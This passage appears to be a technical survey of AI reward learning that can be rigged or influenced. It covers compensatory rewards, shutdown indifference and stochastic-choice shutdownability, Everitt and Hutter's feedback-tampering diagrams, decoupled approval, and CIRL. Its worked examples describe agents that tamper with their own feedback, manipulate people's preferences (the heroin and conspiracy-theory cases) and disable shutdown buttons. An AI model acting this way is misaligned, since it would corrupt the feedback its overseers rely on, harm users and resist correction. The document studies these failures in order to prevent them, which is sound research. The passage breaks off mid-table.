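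However, $R'$ does not affect the compensated agent's choices before the switch. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process has a reason to look for early evidence about its reward function, because that evidence helps it act well later. The compensated agent would give up nothing to get such evidence, or anything else that is useful only under $R'$.

The agent also has no reason to keep the compensation scheme, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, it would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting $C$. They suggest subtracting only $(1-\epsilon)V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1})$, for some small $\epsilon$, to make $C$ more stable. The agent then expects $V^*(R,h_{t+1})$ plus a fraction $\epsilon$ of its reward under $R'$, which restores a little of the incentive to manipulate. In the concert example, $\epsilon$ must be below 1/297, or the robot will again give everyone a wristband.

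Corrective rewards can also apply when the reward function stays the same but someone interrupts the agent and makes it act differently. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, updates its estimate for an action using the next action the agent takes. An interruption can therefore teach the agent that the earlier action was bad. Let $a$ be the action the agent would have taken in the next state $s$, and $a'$ the one that the interruption forces on it. The correction is

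$$\alpha\gamma\bigl[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\bigr],$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of an action, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. Q-learning needs no correction, because it always updates from the best available next action.

### Shifting the reward functions

Armstrong and colleagues describe a related repair for learning processes, in which the compensation is itself a reward function. The designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$. Let $e_\rho(h_m,\pi_0,\xi)$ be the reward function the agent should expect on average if it follows $\pi_0$ from $h_m$ on. When the agent takes an action $a$, the repair calculates how far this action moves the average and adds the difference back:

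$$D(h_ma)=e_\rho(h_m,\pi_0,\xi)-\sum_oP(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_mao,\pi_0,\xi).$$

At the end of the run, the repair sums the shifts $D$ for all the actions taken and adds the total to every reward function that is possible under the original process. (Armstrong and colleagues define the total step by step, which gives the same result.) After the repair, no action changes the expected reward function on average, so the repaired process is unriggable.

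In their example, the agent takes action $a$ or $a'$ and then observes $o$ or $o'$ with equal probability. After $a$ it always learns $R$. After $a'$ it learns $R$ if it sees $o$ and $R'$ if it sees $o'$. The default is $a$, so the expected reward function starts at $R$. Action $a'$ would change it to $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$, so the shift is

$$D(a')=R-\bigl(\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'\bigr)=\tfrac12R-\tfrac12R'.$$

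| History | Original reward function | Repaired reward function |
|---|---|---|
| $ao$ or $ao'$ | $R$ | $R$ |
| $a'o$ | $R$ | $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$ |
| $a'o'$ | $R'$ | $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$ |

The two functions after $a'$ average to $R$, as required. But the repaired process is still influenceable for any set of environments, because the agent learns $R$ with probability 1 after $a$ and probability 0 after $a'$. In an uninfluenceable process, actions cannot change the probability of any single reward function. Theorem 4 provides an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, but that behaviour may itself be undesirable.

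Like some of the functions in that theorem's proof, $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$ has a negative weight, so it penalises whatever $R'$ rewards. Suppose that after the observation the agent can do one of two tasks:

| Task | $R$ | $R'$ | $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$ | $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second task | 9 | 0 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

The first task is better under both $R$ and $R'$. With the original process, the agent always does the first task and earns 10, so it gains nothing by influencing what it learns. With the repaired process, it does the second task after $a'o$ and earns 13.5, and it does the first task after $a'o'$ and earns 10. It expects 11.75 from $a'$ and 10 from $a$. The repair gives the agent a reason to choose $a'$, and half the time it then does the second task, which is worse under both $R$ and $R'$.

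The choice of default also matters here. If the default is $a'$, the expected reward function starts at $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$. The agent then gets this blend after $a$, while $a'$ still reveals $R$ or $R'$. No weight is negative, and the agent always does the first task. A designer using the repair therefore needs to check which reward functions it produces.

### Whose probabilities?

All these methods rely on calculations about the future. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that it knows the relevant probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that if the agent's model differs from the true one, the designer must use the agent's model to calculate the rewards.

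For example, suppose the designer expects one in ten attendees with a wristband to refuse a drink, while the robot expects them all to accept. The corrective reward then subtracts 0.9 for each wristband, but the robot expects a reward of 1, so it expects a net gain of 0.1. That is far more than the expected loss from the extra risk of a penalty, so the robot again gives everyone a wristband.

The repair by shifting has the same weakness. In the two-action example, suppose the designer calculates the shift with equal probabilities, but the agent knows that $o$ follows $a'$ with probability 3/4. The expected reward function after $a'$ is then

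$$\tfrac34\bigl(\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'\bigr)+\tfrac14\bigl(\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'\bigr)=\tfrac54R-\tfrac14R'.$$

After $a$ it is still $R$, so the process is riggable.

Calculating the compensation from the agent's own probabilities restores its indifference even if those probabilities are wrong. But if they are wrong, its actions may affect the event in ways it doesn't expect, and the compensation gives it no reason to avoid those effects.

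### Later proposals for shutdown

Armstrong first proposed compensation as a way to handle shutdown in a 2010 report, *Utility indifference*, well before his paper with O'Rourke. The approach uses a correcting term to keep the expected utility of shutting down equal to that of continuing. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

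Their alternative is to change the agent's preferences so that it has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs that end in shutdown at different times. Having no preference here means choosing at random. No single utility function can represent such preferences, so there is nothing for a correcting term to balance.

To train the agent, they have it repeat the same small task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and they reduce its reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. If $c$ is the value of a coin it collects, the reward is

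$$\lambda^{N-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $i$ is the number of the attempt, $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, the reward for the second attempt is multiplied by about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

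Outside such simple tasks, an agent can rarely choose the exact length of its run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes how it should behave when it can't. The agent estimates how well an option would turn out at each possible run length, then adds up the results without weighting them by the probability of each length. Suppose it can collect 4 coins before an early shutdown or 10 before a late one, and both are equally likely. Disabling the shutdown button would lose the agent one coin either way but make a late shutdown 90% likely. Expected utility would rise from 7 to 8.4, but the unweighted sum would fall from 14 to 12, so the agent leaves the button alone. Unlike an agent that treats shutdown as impossible, it still takes into account what happens if shutdown comes early.

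Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way and tested them on gridworlds they had not seen. They scored usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected for its chosen length, and neutrality as the randomness of its choice of length. With two training algorithms, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. The usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents with an ordinary reward. A language model scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality, but it only had to pick one of five described courses of action. These results show that the training can produce the intended pattern of choices in simple settings, but not yet that a capable agent would allow shutdown.

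In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the method sacrifices too much performance. A neutral agent extends its run only half the time, even when it could collect far more coins by doing so, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of "useful", but maximising it would require the agent to prefer longer runs, and they consider such agents liable to resist shutdown.

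## Do causal diagrams of reward tampering describe the same property?

Compensatory rewards remove an agent's incentive to influence its reward function, but not its ability to do so. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to determine when an agent has such an incentive. They call it *feedback tampering* when an agent influences the feedback that trains its reward function, and they describe three designs that give the agent no incentive to do this. In two of the designs, the learning process is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. In the third, the agent ignores future changes to its reward function, but its learning process can still be riggable.

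### Reading incentives from a diagram

In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Round nodes stand for chance events, square nodes for the agent's decisions, and diamond nodes for the utility it maximises. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can affect only nodes downstream of its decisions and has a reason to affect only those upstream of its utility, so it may gain by controlling a node on a path from a decision to the utility. However, if every path from the node to the utility passes through a later decision of the same agent, the node matters only as information, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

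In Everitt and Hutter's running example, an agent gathers rocks or diamonds for a user. The user's reward parameter $\Theta_*$ determines which of them the user wants. At step $t$ the world is in state $S_t$, the agent receives feedback $D_t$, which depends on $S_t$ and $\Theta_*$, and then takes the action $A_t$. A standard agent feeds all its feedback so far into a *reward model*, a program that turns feedback into an estimate of $\Theta_*$. It scores the current state by that estimate to get the reward $r_t$. Its diagram contains these two paths:

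$$\begin{aligned}
&A_1\to S_2\to r_2 &&\text{(doing the task)}\\
&A_1\to S_2\to D_2\to r_2 &&\text{(changing how the task is scored)}
\end{aligned}$$

The paper's appendix gives a small example. An expert has truthfully told the agent that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has two actions left. With each action, it can gather a rock, which always succeeds; try to gather a diamond, which succeeds a quarter of the time; or ask a fool, who always says "rocks". The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it gathers something that matches the latest feedback. Trying twice for a diamond has an expected reward of $0.25+0.25=0.5$, while asking the fool and then gathering a rock earns 1, so the standard agent asks the fool.

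### Ignoring future changes

The simplest remedy builds on a proposal that Everitt and Hutter trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, which is to let the agent score its possible futures by its *current* reward function. If $\Theta_t$ is the agent's estimate at step $t$ and $m$ is the last step, the agent looks for a policy that maximises

$$\sum_{k=t}^{m}R(S_k;\Theta_t).$$

The agent needs direct access to the reward function for this, so that it can evaluate a state without visiting it. Learning to predict rewards from experience would not be enough, because if the agent tampered by accident a few times, a good predictor would learn that tampering leads to high rewards.

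An agent that scores by its current reward function can still have a reason to tamper. If it foresees that feedback will change its goals, it will try to prevent the feedback, because its later self would otherwise stop pursuing the current goal. Everitt and Hutter imagine a version of the example in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to tell it their opinions. At first the agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other.

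Their remedy is to have the agent plan as if its later selves would also maximise $R(\cdot;\Theta_t)$. They call this agent *TI-unaware*, where TI stands for time inconsistency. In the diagram of the agent's beliefs, no path leads from future feedback to its reward, so the agent neither seeks nor avoids feedback. A corrective reward can produce the same behaviour, since it makes an agent act as if it would pursue its present reward function for the whole run. The TI-unaware agent needs no corrective reward, but it plans with a false belief about its own future.

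This false belief can be harmful. Suppose the agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It predicts that after a million diamonds the user will want no more and will try to change the agent's reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards making more diamonds.

The remedy also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's decisions. If other agents inspect the reward function before they agree to cooperate, for example, changing it can lead to outcomes that score higher even under the agent's current reward function.

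### Inferring what the user wants

*Uninfluenceable reward modelling* replaces the reward model with Bayesian inference. The agent's reward depends directly on $\Theta_*$, which the agent never sees, so it maximises an expected value:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{k=t}^{m}R(S_k;\Theta_*)\Bigm|S_{1:t},D_{1:t},\pi\Bigr].$$

In the diagram, arrows lead from $\Theta_*$ to the feedback and to the rewards, but none leads from the feedback to the rewards. Feedback can affect the rewards only by informing the agent's later decisions. The agent therefore has an incentive to get accurate feedback and to repair a broken feedback channel. It learns nothing from the fool, who says "rocks" whatever the user wants.

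To draw such conclusions, the agent needs the probabilities $P(D_t\mid S_t,\Theta_*)$, which describe the feedback it should expect in each situation from each kind of user. In the model, it can't learn them from experience because it never observes $\Theta_*$, so the designer has to supply them, including the probabilities for feedback that the agent has tampered with.

Suppose the designer mistakenly describes the fool as equally reliable as the expert. If the user wants diamonds and the agent asks the fool, the agent becomes certain that the user wants rocks, much like the child who wrongly believes that its parents agree. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent ignore future changes to the designer's probabilities, so that it at least doesn't resist when someone corrects them.

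### Imagining feedback to a safe policy

*Counterfactual reward modelling* keeps the reward model but gives it imagined feedback. The designer chooses a safe policy, such as one trained to modest competence in an isolated simulation. The agent then evaluates a policy $\pi$ as follows:

1. It predicts the states and feedback that $\pi$ would lead to.
2. It infers $\Theta_*$ from them.
3. It predicts the feedback $\tilde D_{1:m}$ that the safe policy would have received from a user with that $\Theta_*$, starting from the same initial state.
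4. It feeds $\tilde D_{1:m}$ into the reward model $RM$ and scores the states from step 1 by the result.

The policy's score is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}R\bigl(S_k;RM(\tilde D_{1:m})\bigr).$$

This is Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual construction, with the safe policy as the default and the reward model as the original learning process. The diagram has real and imagined copies of most nodes, and no arrow leads from the agent's real actions to the imagined feedback.

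Step 3 samples the imagined feedback anew, so the agent averages over users' random errors, whereas the stratified agent holds them fixed.

Both counterfactual and uninfluenceable reward modelling rely on the designer's description of how users give feedback, but they are vulnerable to different mistakes. Suppose the designer mixes up two labels, so that $\Theta_*=1$ means the user asks for rocks in the feedback probabilities but wants diamonds in the reward formula. The uninfluenceable agent infers $\Theta_*$ and maximises the corresponding reward, so it will gather diamonds for users who ask for rocks. The counterfactual agent uses $\Theta_*$ only to predict what the user would say. It predicts "rocks", and its reward model correctly maps that word to a reward for gathering rocks.

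In the case with two actions, all three remedies make the agent go for diamonds, provided that the safe policy doesn't ask the fool and the designer has described the fool correctly. The expert has already given feedback in that case, so it can't show which agents would seek feedback themselves. Suppose instead that the agent has ten actions and has received no feedback, the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the safe policy is to ask the expert. Until the agent gets feedback, its reward model gives the two possible preferences equal weight.

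| Agent | Best plan | Value by its own estimate | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ask the fool, then gather rocks | 9 | 4.5 |
| Ignores future changes | gather rocks without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Uninfluenceable reward modelling | ask the expert and follow the answer | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| Counterfactual reward modelling | ask the expert and follow the answer | 5.625 | 5.625 |

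After asking the expert, an agent has nine actions left. They are worth 9 if the user wants rocks and $9\cdot\tfrac14=2.25$ if the user wants diamonds, so the average is 5.625. The agent that ignores future changes never asks on purpose, because it assigns no value to information that could change its goal.

### Translating one model into the other

In a 2020 post, Armstrong translated Everitt and Hutter's model into the one he used with his own co-authors. Everitt and Hutter split each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, which carries information about the reward function. Armstrong's histories contain both. His translation then matches up the remaining parts:

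- The agent's rule for getting from data to a reward function corresponds to the learning process $\rho$.
- Everitt and Hutter's environment and the user's parameter $\Theta_*$ together correspond to the environment $\mu$.

The parameter representing what the user wants becomes part of the environment because, to the agent, it is another unknown that affects its future observations.

The two models also assign rewards at different times. A standard agent in Everitt and Hutter's model scores each state on arrival, using the feedback received so far, while the value formula $V$ uses the reward function learned by the end. Armstrong accounts for this by also applying $R$ and $\rho$ to unfinished histories. This change can affect the agent's choices only if the learning process is riggable.

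If the process is uninfluenceable, the correspondence becomes

$$(\mu,\eta)\;\longleftrightarrow\;(\mu_{\mathrm{rt}},\Theta_*),$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{rt}}$ is the environment in the reward-tampering model and $\eta$ is the rule that assigns reward functions to environments. In a footnote, Armstrong points out that the pairs are equivalent but their members are not. Suppose the agent knows the map and only needs to learn what the user wants. Then there is one $\mu_{\mathrm{rt}}$, the map, and $\Theta_*$ is either "rocks" or "diamonds". In Armstrong's model there are two environments, one where the expert would say "rocks" and another where the expert would say "diamonds". The rule $\eta$ is just a table that lists the reward function for each. Someone who knew only $\Theta_*$ would know what this user wants, but someone who knew only $\eta$ would not. They would also need to know $\mu$, which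 contains more information than the map.

With this translation we can check a claim that Armstrong and colleagues state without a proof, namely that uninfluenceable and counterfactual reward modelling are both uninfluenceable in their sense. For uninfluenceable reward modelling, let $\eta$ give each reward function the probability that the user has that reward function in the environment $\mu$. Then

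$$P(\Theta_*=\theta\mid h_n)=\sum_\mu P(\Theta_*=\theta\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi),$$

which is exactly what the definition requires. It also covers two users who want different things but would always give the same feedback. They share an environment, and $\eta$ divides the probability between their reward functions according to the prior.

For counterfactual reward modelling, $\eta$ is the rule $\eta_{\pi_0}$ from the counterfactual construction, with the safe policy as $\pi_0$, so the process is again uninfluenceable.

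The agent that ignores future changes fails the test because its reward model still learns from real feedback. In the example with ten actions, asking the expert leads to each reward function with probability 1/2, while asking the fool always leads to the reward for rocks. The expected reward function therefore depends on whom the agent asks, so the process is riggable. Ignoring future changes affects how the agent plans but not how it learns, so it will still adopt the fool's answer if its ordinary work takes it past the fool.

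### Where incentive and influence come apart

Armstrong and colleagues write that being riggable is "akin to" having a feedback tampering incentive. The two often go together, but an agent can have either without the other:

| Case | Is the process riggable? | Does the agent expect to gain by influencing it? |
|---|---|---|
| The child knows that its parents disagree, and banking is easier | yes | yes |
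| The child knows that its parents disagree, and both careers are equally easy | yes | no |
| The rock gatherer ignores future changes | yes | no |
| The chess player can swap its reward functions before the coin flip | no | yes |
| The child's parents answer independently, each equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | no | no |

A diagram contains arrows but no probabilities, so it can't distinguish all these cases. In the bottom row, a path leads from the child's choice of parent through the answer to its reward, although the child gains nothing from the choice. Everitt and Hutter therefore say only that an agent *may* have an incentive when there is such a path. Without one, the agent has no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. The path can still be a useful warning in the bottom row, because a diary that revealed one parent's opinion would give the child a reason to choose.

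Everitt and Hutter also express the absence of influence as an equation. For every policy $\pi$ and every possible value $\theta$,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[P(\Theta_*=\theta\mid S_{1:m},D_{1:m})\bigm|\pi\bigr]=P(\Theta_*=\theta).$$

This is the stricter condition that the agent can't change the expected probability of any single reward function, which the chess player meets too.

The diagram rules out the swap only if it shows the real causes. If the coin is ordinary, the diagram must contain a path from the swap to the reward function. A diagram of the artificial environments, in which the swap changes the coin instead of the goal, has no such path but predicts the same histories. The diagrams are therefore closest to Armstrong's 2017 definition of "uninfluenceable", which doesn't allow the artificial environments to replace the original ones.

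A 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as additional authors, uses "uninfluenceable" more loosely. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. The revision also renames two of the remedies, calling the TI-unaware agent "TI-ignoring" and uninfluenceable reward modelling "direct learning".

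Inferring $\Theta_*$ is safe only if no path leads from the agent's actions to $\Theta_*$. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that invents a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything. If the user's real wishes stay the same, the drug only corrupts the feedback, and an agent with the right feedback probabilities will discount the approval. If the drug changes what the user really wants, the diagram is wrong and gives no such guarantee.

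### Asking about one action while taking another

Inferring $\Theta_*$ and predicting what feedback people would have given a safe policy both require a correct model of how people give feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that needs no such model. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, $k$. The rating then makes $k$ more or less likely in future.

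The agent maximises only its immediate approval, so the supervisor's rating $\delta(s,k)$ has to take the long-term consequences of $k$ into account. The method also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If the agent's action leads to the state $s'$, the agent sees the rating

$$\delta(s,k)+c_{s'},$$

where $c_{s'}$ may depend on what the agent did but not on what it asked.

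Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent sees. An ordinary agent receives a rating for the action it takes, so it sees 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, and learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent instead asks about an action drawn independently of the one it takes, and let $p$ be the probability that it presses the button. On average it sees $1+10p$ when it asks about working and $10p$ when it asks about pressing the button, so the average rating for working is 1 higher whatever the value of $p$.

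The general proof uses the policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each rating. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the average adjustment is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr].$$

The last factor is 0 because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. This leaves the adjustment the agent would make without tampering. Uesato and colleagues also give a version for Q-learning, which has to correct for the agent asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the agent can still tamper.

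The proof fails if tampering raises the ratings for some questions more than others. Suppose the button adds 10 to the rating only when the agent asks about pressing it. The average ratings are then 1 for working and $10p$ for pressing the button, where $p$ is the probability that the agent presses it. An agent that already presses the button more than one time in ten will learn to press it more.

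Uesato and colleagues tested the method with neural-network policies in REALab, a simulated 3D environment designed for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents did not and still performed the task well. The ratings contained no information about tampering, so the agents couldn't have learned to avoid it from the supervisor's disapproval. But the ratings were synthetic and fully reflected long-term consequences, which a human supervisor may not be able to judge.

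Decoupled approval learns from real feedback about the agent's current situation, so it doesn't need a default policy or a prediction of what people would have said under one. But it guarantees less than the counterfactual construction. The agent can still influence the ratings it learns, since pressing the button raises all of them, but this doesn't change which action is rated highest. And if an earlier action has changed what the supervisor approves of, the agent will follow the new opinion. The agent had no incentive to cause that change, but the method doesn't undo it.

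### Removing only some paths

Everitt and Hutter describe counterfactual reward modelling as letting the agent pursue reward through the states but not through the feedback. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same idea to any *delicate state*, a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to an end.

In its simplest example, a person is standing on a short path. The agent can take a longer path, or it can barge the person into the river and then take the short path. Suppose the long path gives a reward of 1, barging gives −1, and the short path gives 5 if it is clear and −5 if the person is on it. An ordinary agent barges and expects $-1+5=4$. An agent with a path-specific objective values this plan as if the person were still on the path, which gives $-1-5=-6$, so it takes the long path.

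The agent still responds to where the person actually is. If it barges by accident while exploring during training, it then takes the short path and earns more than an agent that never takes it. Responding to the actual state would be a weakness if the delicate state were the agent's feedback, because an agent that accidentally corrupted its feedback would then follow the corrupted feedback. Counterfactual reward modelling avoids this by using the feedback the agent would have received if it had followed the safe policy from the beginning of the run.

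In another of the paper's examples, the delicate state is people's preferences. Uninfluenceable reward modelling has to assume that the agent can't affect what people really want. A path-specific objective doesn't need that assumption. It removes the agent's reason to change people's preferences, though the agent may still change them as a side effect.

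## Is there a fixed reward for the agent to learn?

An uninfluenceable learner needs a fact to learn about. In each model so far, that fact comes from something the agent cannot influence: the rule $\eta$, the user's parameter $\Theta_*$ or the outcome of a default policy. But people may not have a complete reward function before the agent acts, and if they do, the agent may be able to change it.

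### Treating the reward as a hidden quantity

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that explains someone's behaviour, so it needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often:

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}.$$

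Here $\theta$ determines the person's reward function, $Q$ is the value of an action under it, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee, the drink they prefer is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0, and $\beta=2$. They then choose their preferred drink 88% of the time. If both preferences are equally likely at first, seeing the person choose coffee once raises the probability that they prefer coffee from 0.5 to 0.88.

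In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot act in the same world and share the reward $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$, where $a_H$ is the person's action and $a_R$ the robot's. The person knows $\theta$ from the start, but the robot never observes $\theta$ or the reward and has to infer them from what the person does.

Because $\theta$ is fixed before the robot's first action, the robot's learning process is uninfluenceable by construction. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made much the same point in a comment on one of Armstrong's posts.

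### Behaviour that fits several rewards

Suppose someone always chooses apples over pears. They may prefer apples and choose well, prefer pears and always choose badly, or have no preference and take apples out of habit. If a learner starts out considering these explanations equally likely, each will still have probability 1/3 after a thousand choices, because they all predict the same choices. The learning process is uninfluenceable, but the learner never finds out what the person wants.

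Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing an agent's behaviour can't resolve this ambiguity if we don't know how rational the agent is. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) adds that even infinite data would not help if the person's way of planning could be any function from rewards to behaviour. It investigates two assumptions that might help. The learner could first watch people do tasks whose reward it already knows, to find out how they plan, or it could assume that people are usually close to optimal. Either way, the designer has to supply something that the person's behaviour doesn't reveal.

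### Can a CIRL agent still manipulate people?

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that an agent with such an incomplete model of people would be motivated to manipulate them. If the agent could predict and control what people say, it could make them confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise.

The commenter jessicata replied with a numerical example. An agent assigns probability 0.4 to a person liking heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. After the agent acts, the person says whether they like heroin, and the agent assumes 80% of such statements are correct. Giving heroin has an expected value of $0.4\cdot5-0.6\cdot5=-1$. The agent expects to learn as much from the person's answer whether or not it gives heroin, so it doesn't give it.

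In reality, perhaps everyone given heroin says they like it. The agent's model is then wrong, but the agent can't exploit an effect it doesn't predict. Christiano argued that this holds generally. If an agent takes what people say as evidence of their preferences because it overlooks its influence on them, it has no reason to use that influence. He wrote that he couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that would manipulate people in the way Armstrong described.

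An agent with two separate models could, though. In jessicata's reconstruction of Armstrong's argument, one model predicts what the person will say and the other interprets it. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that a person given heroin will say they like it. The second model ignores the effect of the drug, so this answer raises its probability that the person likes heroin to

$$\frac{0.4\cdot0.8}{0.4\cdot0.8+0.6\cdot0.2}=\frac{8}{11}.$$

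Giving heroin now has an expected value of $\tfrac{8}{11}\cdot5-\tfrac{3}{11}\cdot5\approx2.3$, so the agent gives it. This learning process is riggable. Both commenters considered the design odd, and jessicata knew of nobody who had advocated it. But a designer could create it accidentally by letting the agent improve its predictions from experience while keeping the original rule for interpreting what people say.

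Armstrong answered that he had a different agent in mind, one that assumes people are always rational. This agent predicts that a person will take more heroin if the agent forces the drug on them and will refuse it otherwise. For both choices to be rational, the person must like heroin when someone forces it on them and dislike it the rest of the time. The agent's predictions and interpretations are now consistent, and the person had this combined preference from the start. The agent can't change the preference, but it can still decide which half applies.

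We can write the combined reward as

$$J\,(R'+b)+(1-J)\,R,$$

where $J$ is 1 if the agent forces heroin on the person and 0 otherwise, $R'$ rewards taking more heroin, and $R$ rewards refusing it. The constant $b$ represents how the person feels about being forced. It has no effect on what they do afterwards, so their behaviour after the injection can't reveal it. If the agent can earn 1 under both $R'$ and $R$, it will force heroin on the person whenever it expects $b$ to be positive. The decision therefore depends on the agent's prior over $b$, unless the person foresees what the agent might do and can object beforehand. A preference for simple explanations may not give a safe prior, since a creature that just wants heroin is much simpler to describe than a human being.

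Christiano's reply shows that an ordinary CIRL agent has no incentive to rig what it learns, but the agent could still learn the wrong thing without rigging anything. Christiano doubted that anyone could build a good enough model of how people's behaviour relates to their values, and Armstrong said he had yet to see a decent one. A reply under *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes CIRL as "bias free in principle, but not in practice".

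### Do people have values before they reflect?

CIRL assumes that the person knows $\theta$. Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* debated whether this could be true of ambitious values about the long-term future. The first commenter thought many narrow, everyday values probably exist before the agent acts, so IRL should be able to recover them. The same commenter thought preferences about the distant future probably don't exist yet in enough detail to act on, and that people would have to develop them through reflection.

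Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people's values are already implicit in the algorithm the brain runs, even if nobody has spelled them out. The algorithm has several inconsistent interpretations, but some are more natural than others, and Occam's razor should select the right ones. The commenter also asked why anyone should care about values that appear only at the end of a long reflection. If people already care about the outcome, they in effect already have those values.

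The first commenter replied that caring about one's own reflection is a narrow value, which people can have without knowing where the reflection will lead. The brain's algorithm causes both a person's behaviour and their eventual ambitious values:

$$\text{behaviour}\longleftarrow\text{algorithm}\longrightarrow\text{ambitious values}.$$

IRL instead assumes that values cause behaviour. If the ambitious values don't exist yet, they can't explain what the person is doing now. The appeal to Occam's razor also faces Mindermann and Armstrong's objection that the razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents.

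The definition of uninfluenceable only requires the environment to determine the reward function, though, not values to cause behaviour, and the environment includes the person's brain. Suppose someone will favour a small, happy population or a large one, depending on which they first read a book defending. Both dispositions are facts about their brain, and a designer could build an uninfluenceable process on either by fixing the reading order in the default policy. But if the agent may choose the order and then accept the person's conclusion, the process is riggable.

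People might have preferences about how to reflect, and these could settle the reading order. Christiano reported, from a single conversation, that the computer scientist Stuart Russell held roughly this view. An IRL agent would learn how people want to deliberate and then carry out that deliberation, instead of learning their views on population ethics directly. This works as long as people have such preferences before the agent influences them. The first commenter saw less use for learning ambitious values, because anyone who trusts a process of reflection could use it to decide what the agent should do.

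### When the agent changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops the assumption that $\theta$ is fixed. In its model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the agent's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next reward function:

$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's whole cognitive state, including any beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the agent's actions.

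In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. He rates each action as follows:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will always show him conspiracy theories, because over three steps this gets it $-100+100+100=100$, while doing nothing gets it 30. Never showing him conspiracy theories is best under his natural reward function, but always showing them is best under the one he has as a conspiracy theorist, so no policy is best under both.

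Most readers will side with the natural Bob, but the same numbers also describe another case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Here it is less clear that the trainer should do nothing. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no general rule based only on the reward functions and how they change can treat Bob and Diana differently. A richer description might distinguish them, but the designer would have to know which details to include.

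### Eight objectives, none of them satisfactory

The paper compares eight ways of choosing which reward function should count, and applies them to Bob, Diana and several other people. One is Derek, whose example is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he will hate it once he becomes one. The table gives the best policy for each objective if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious.

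| Objective | Which reward function scores each step | Bob | Derek |
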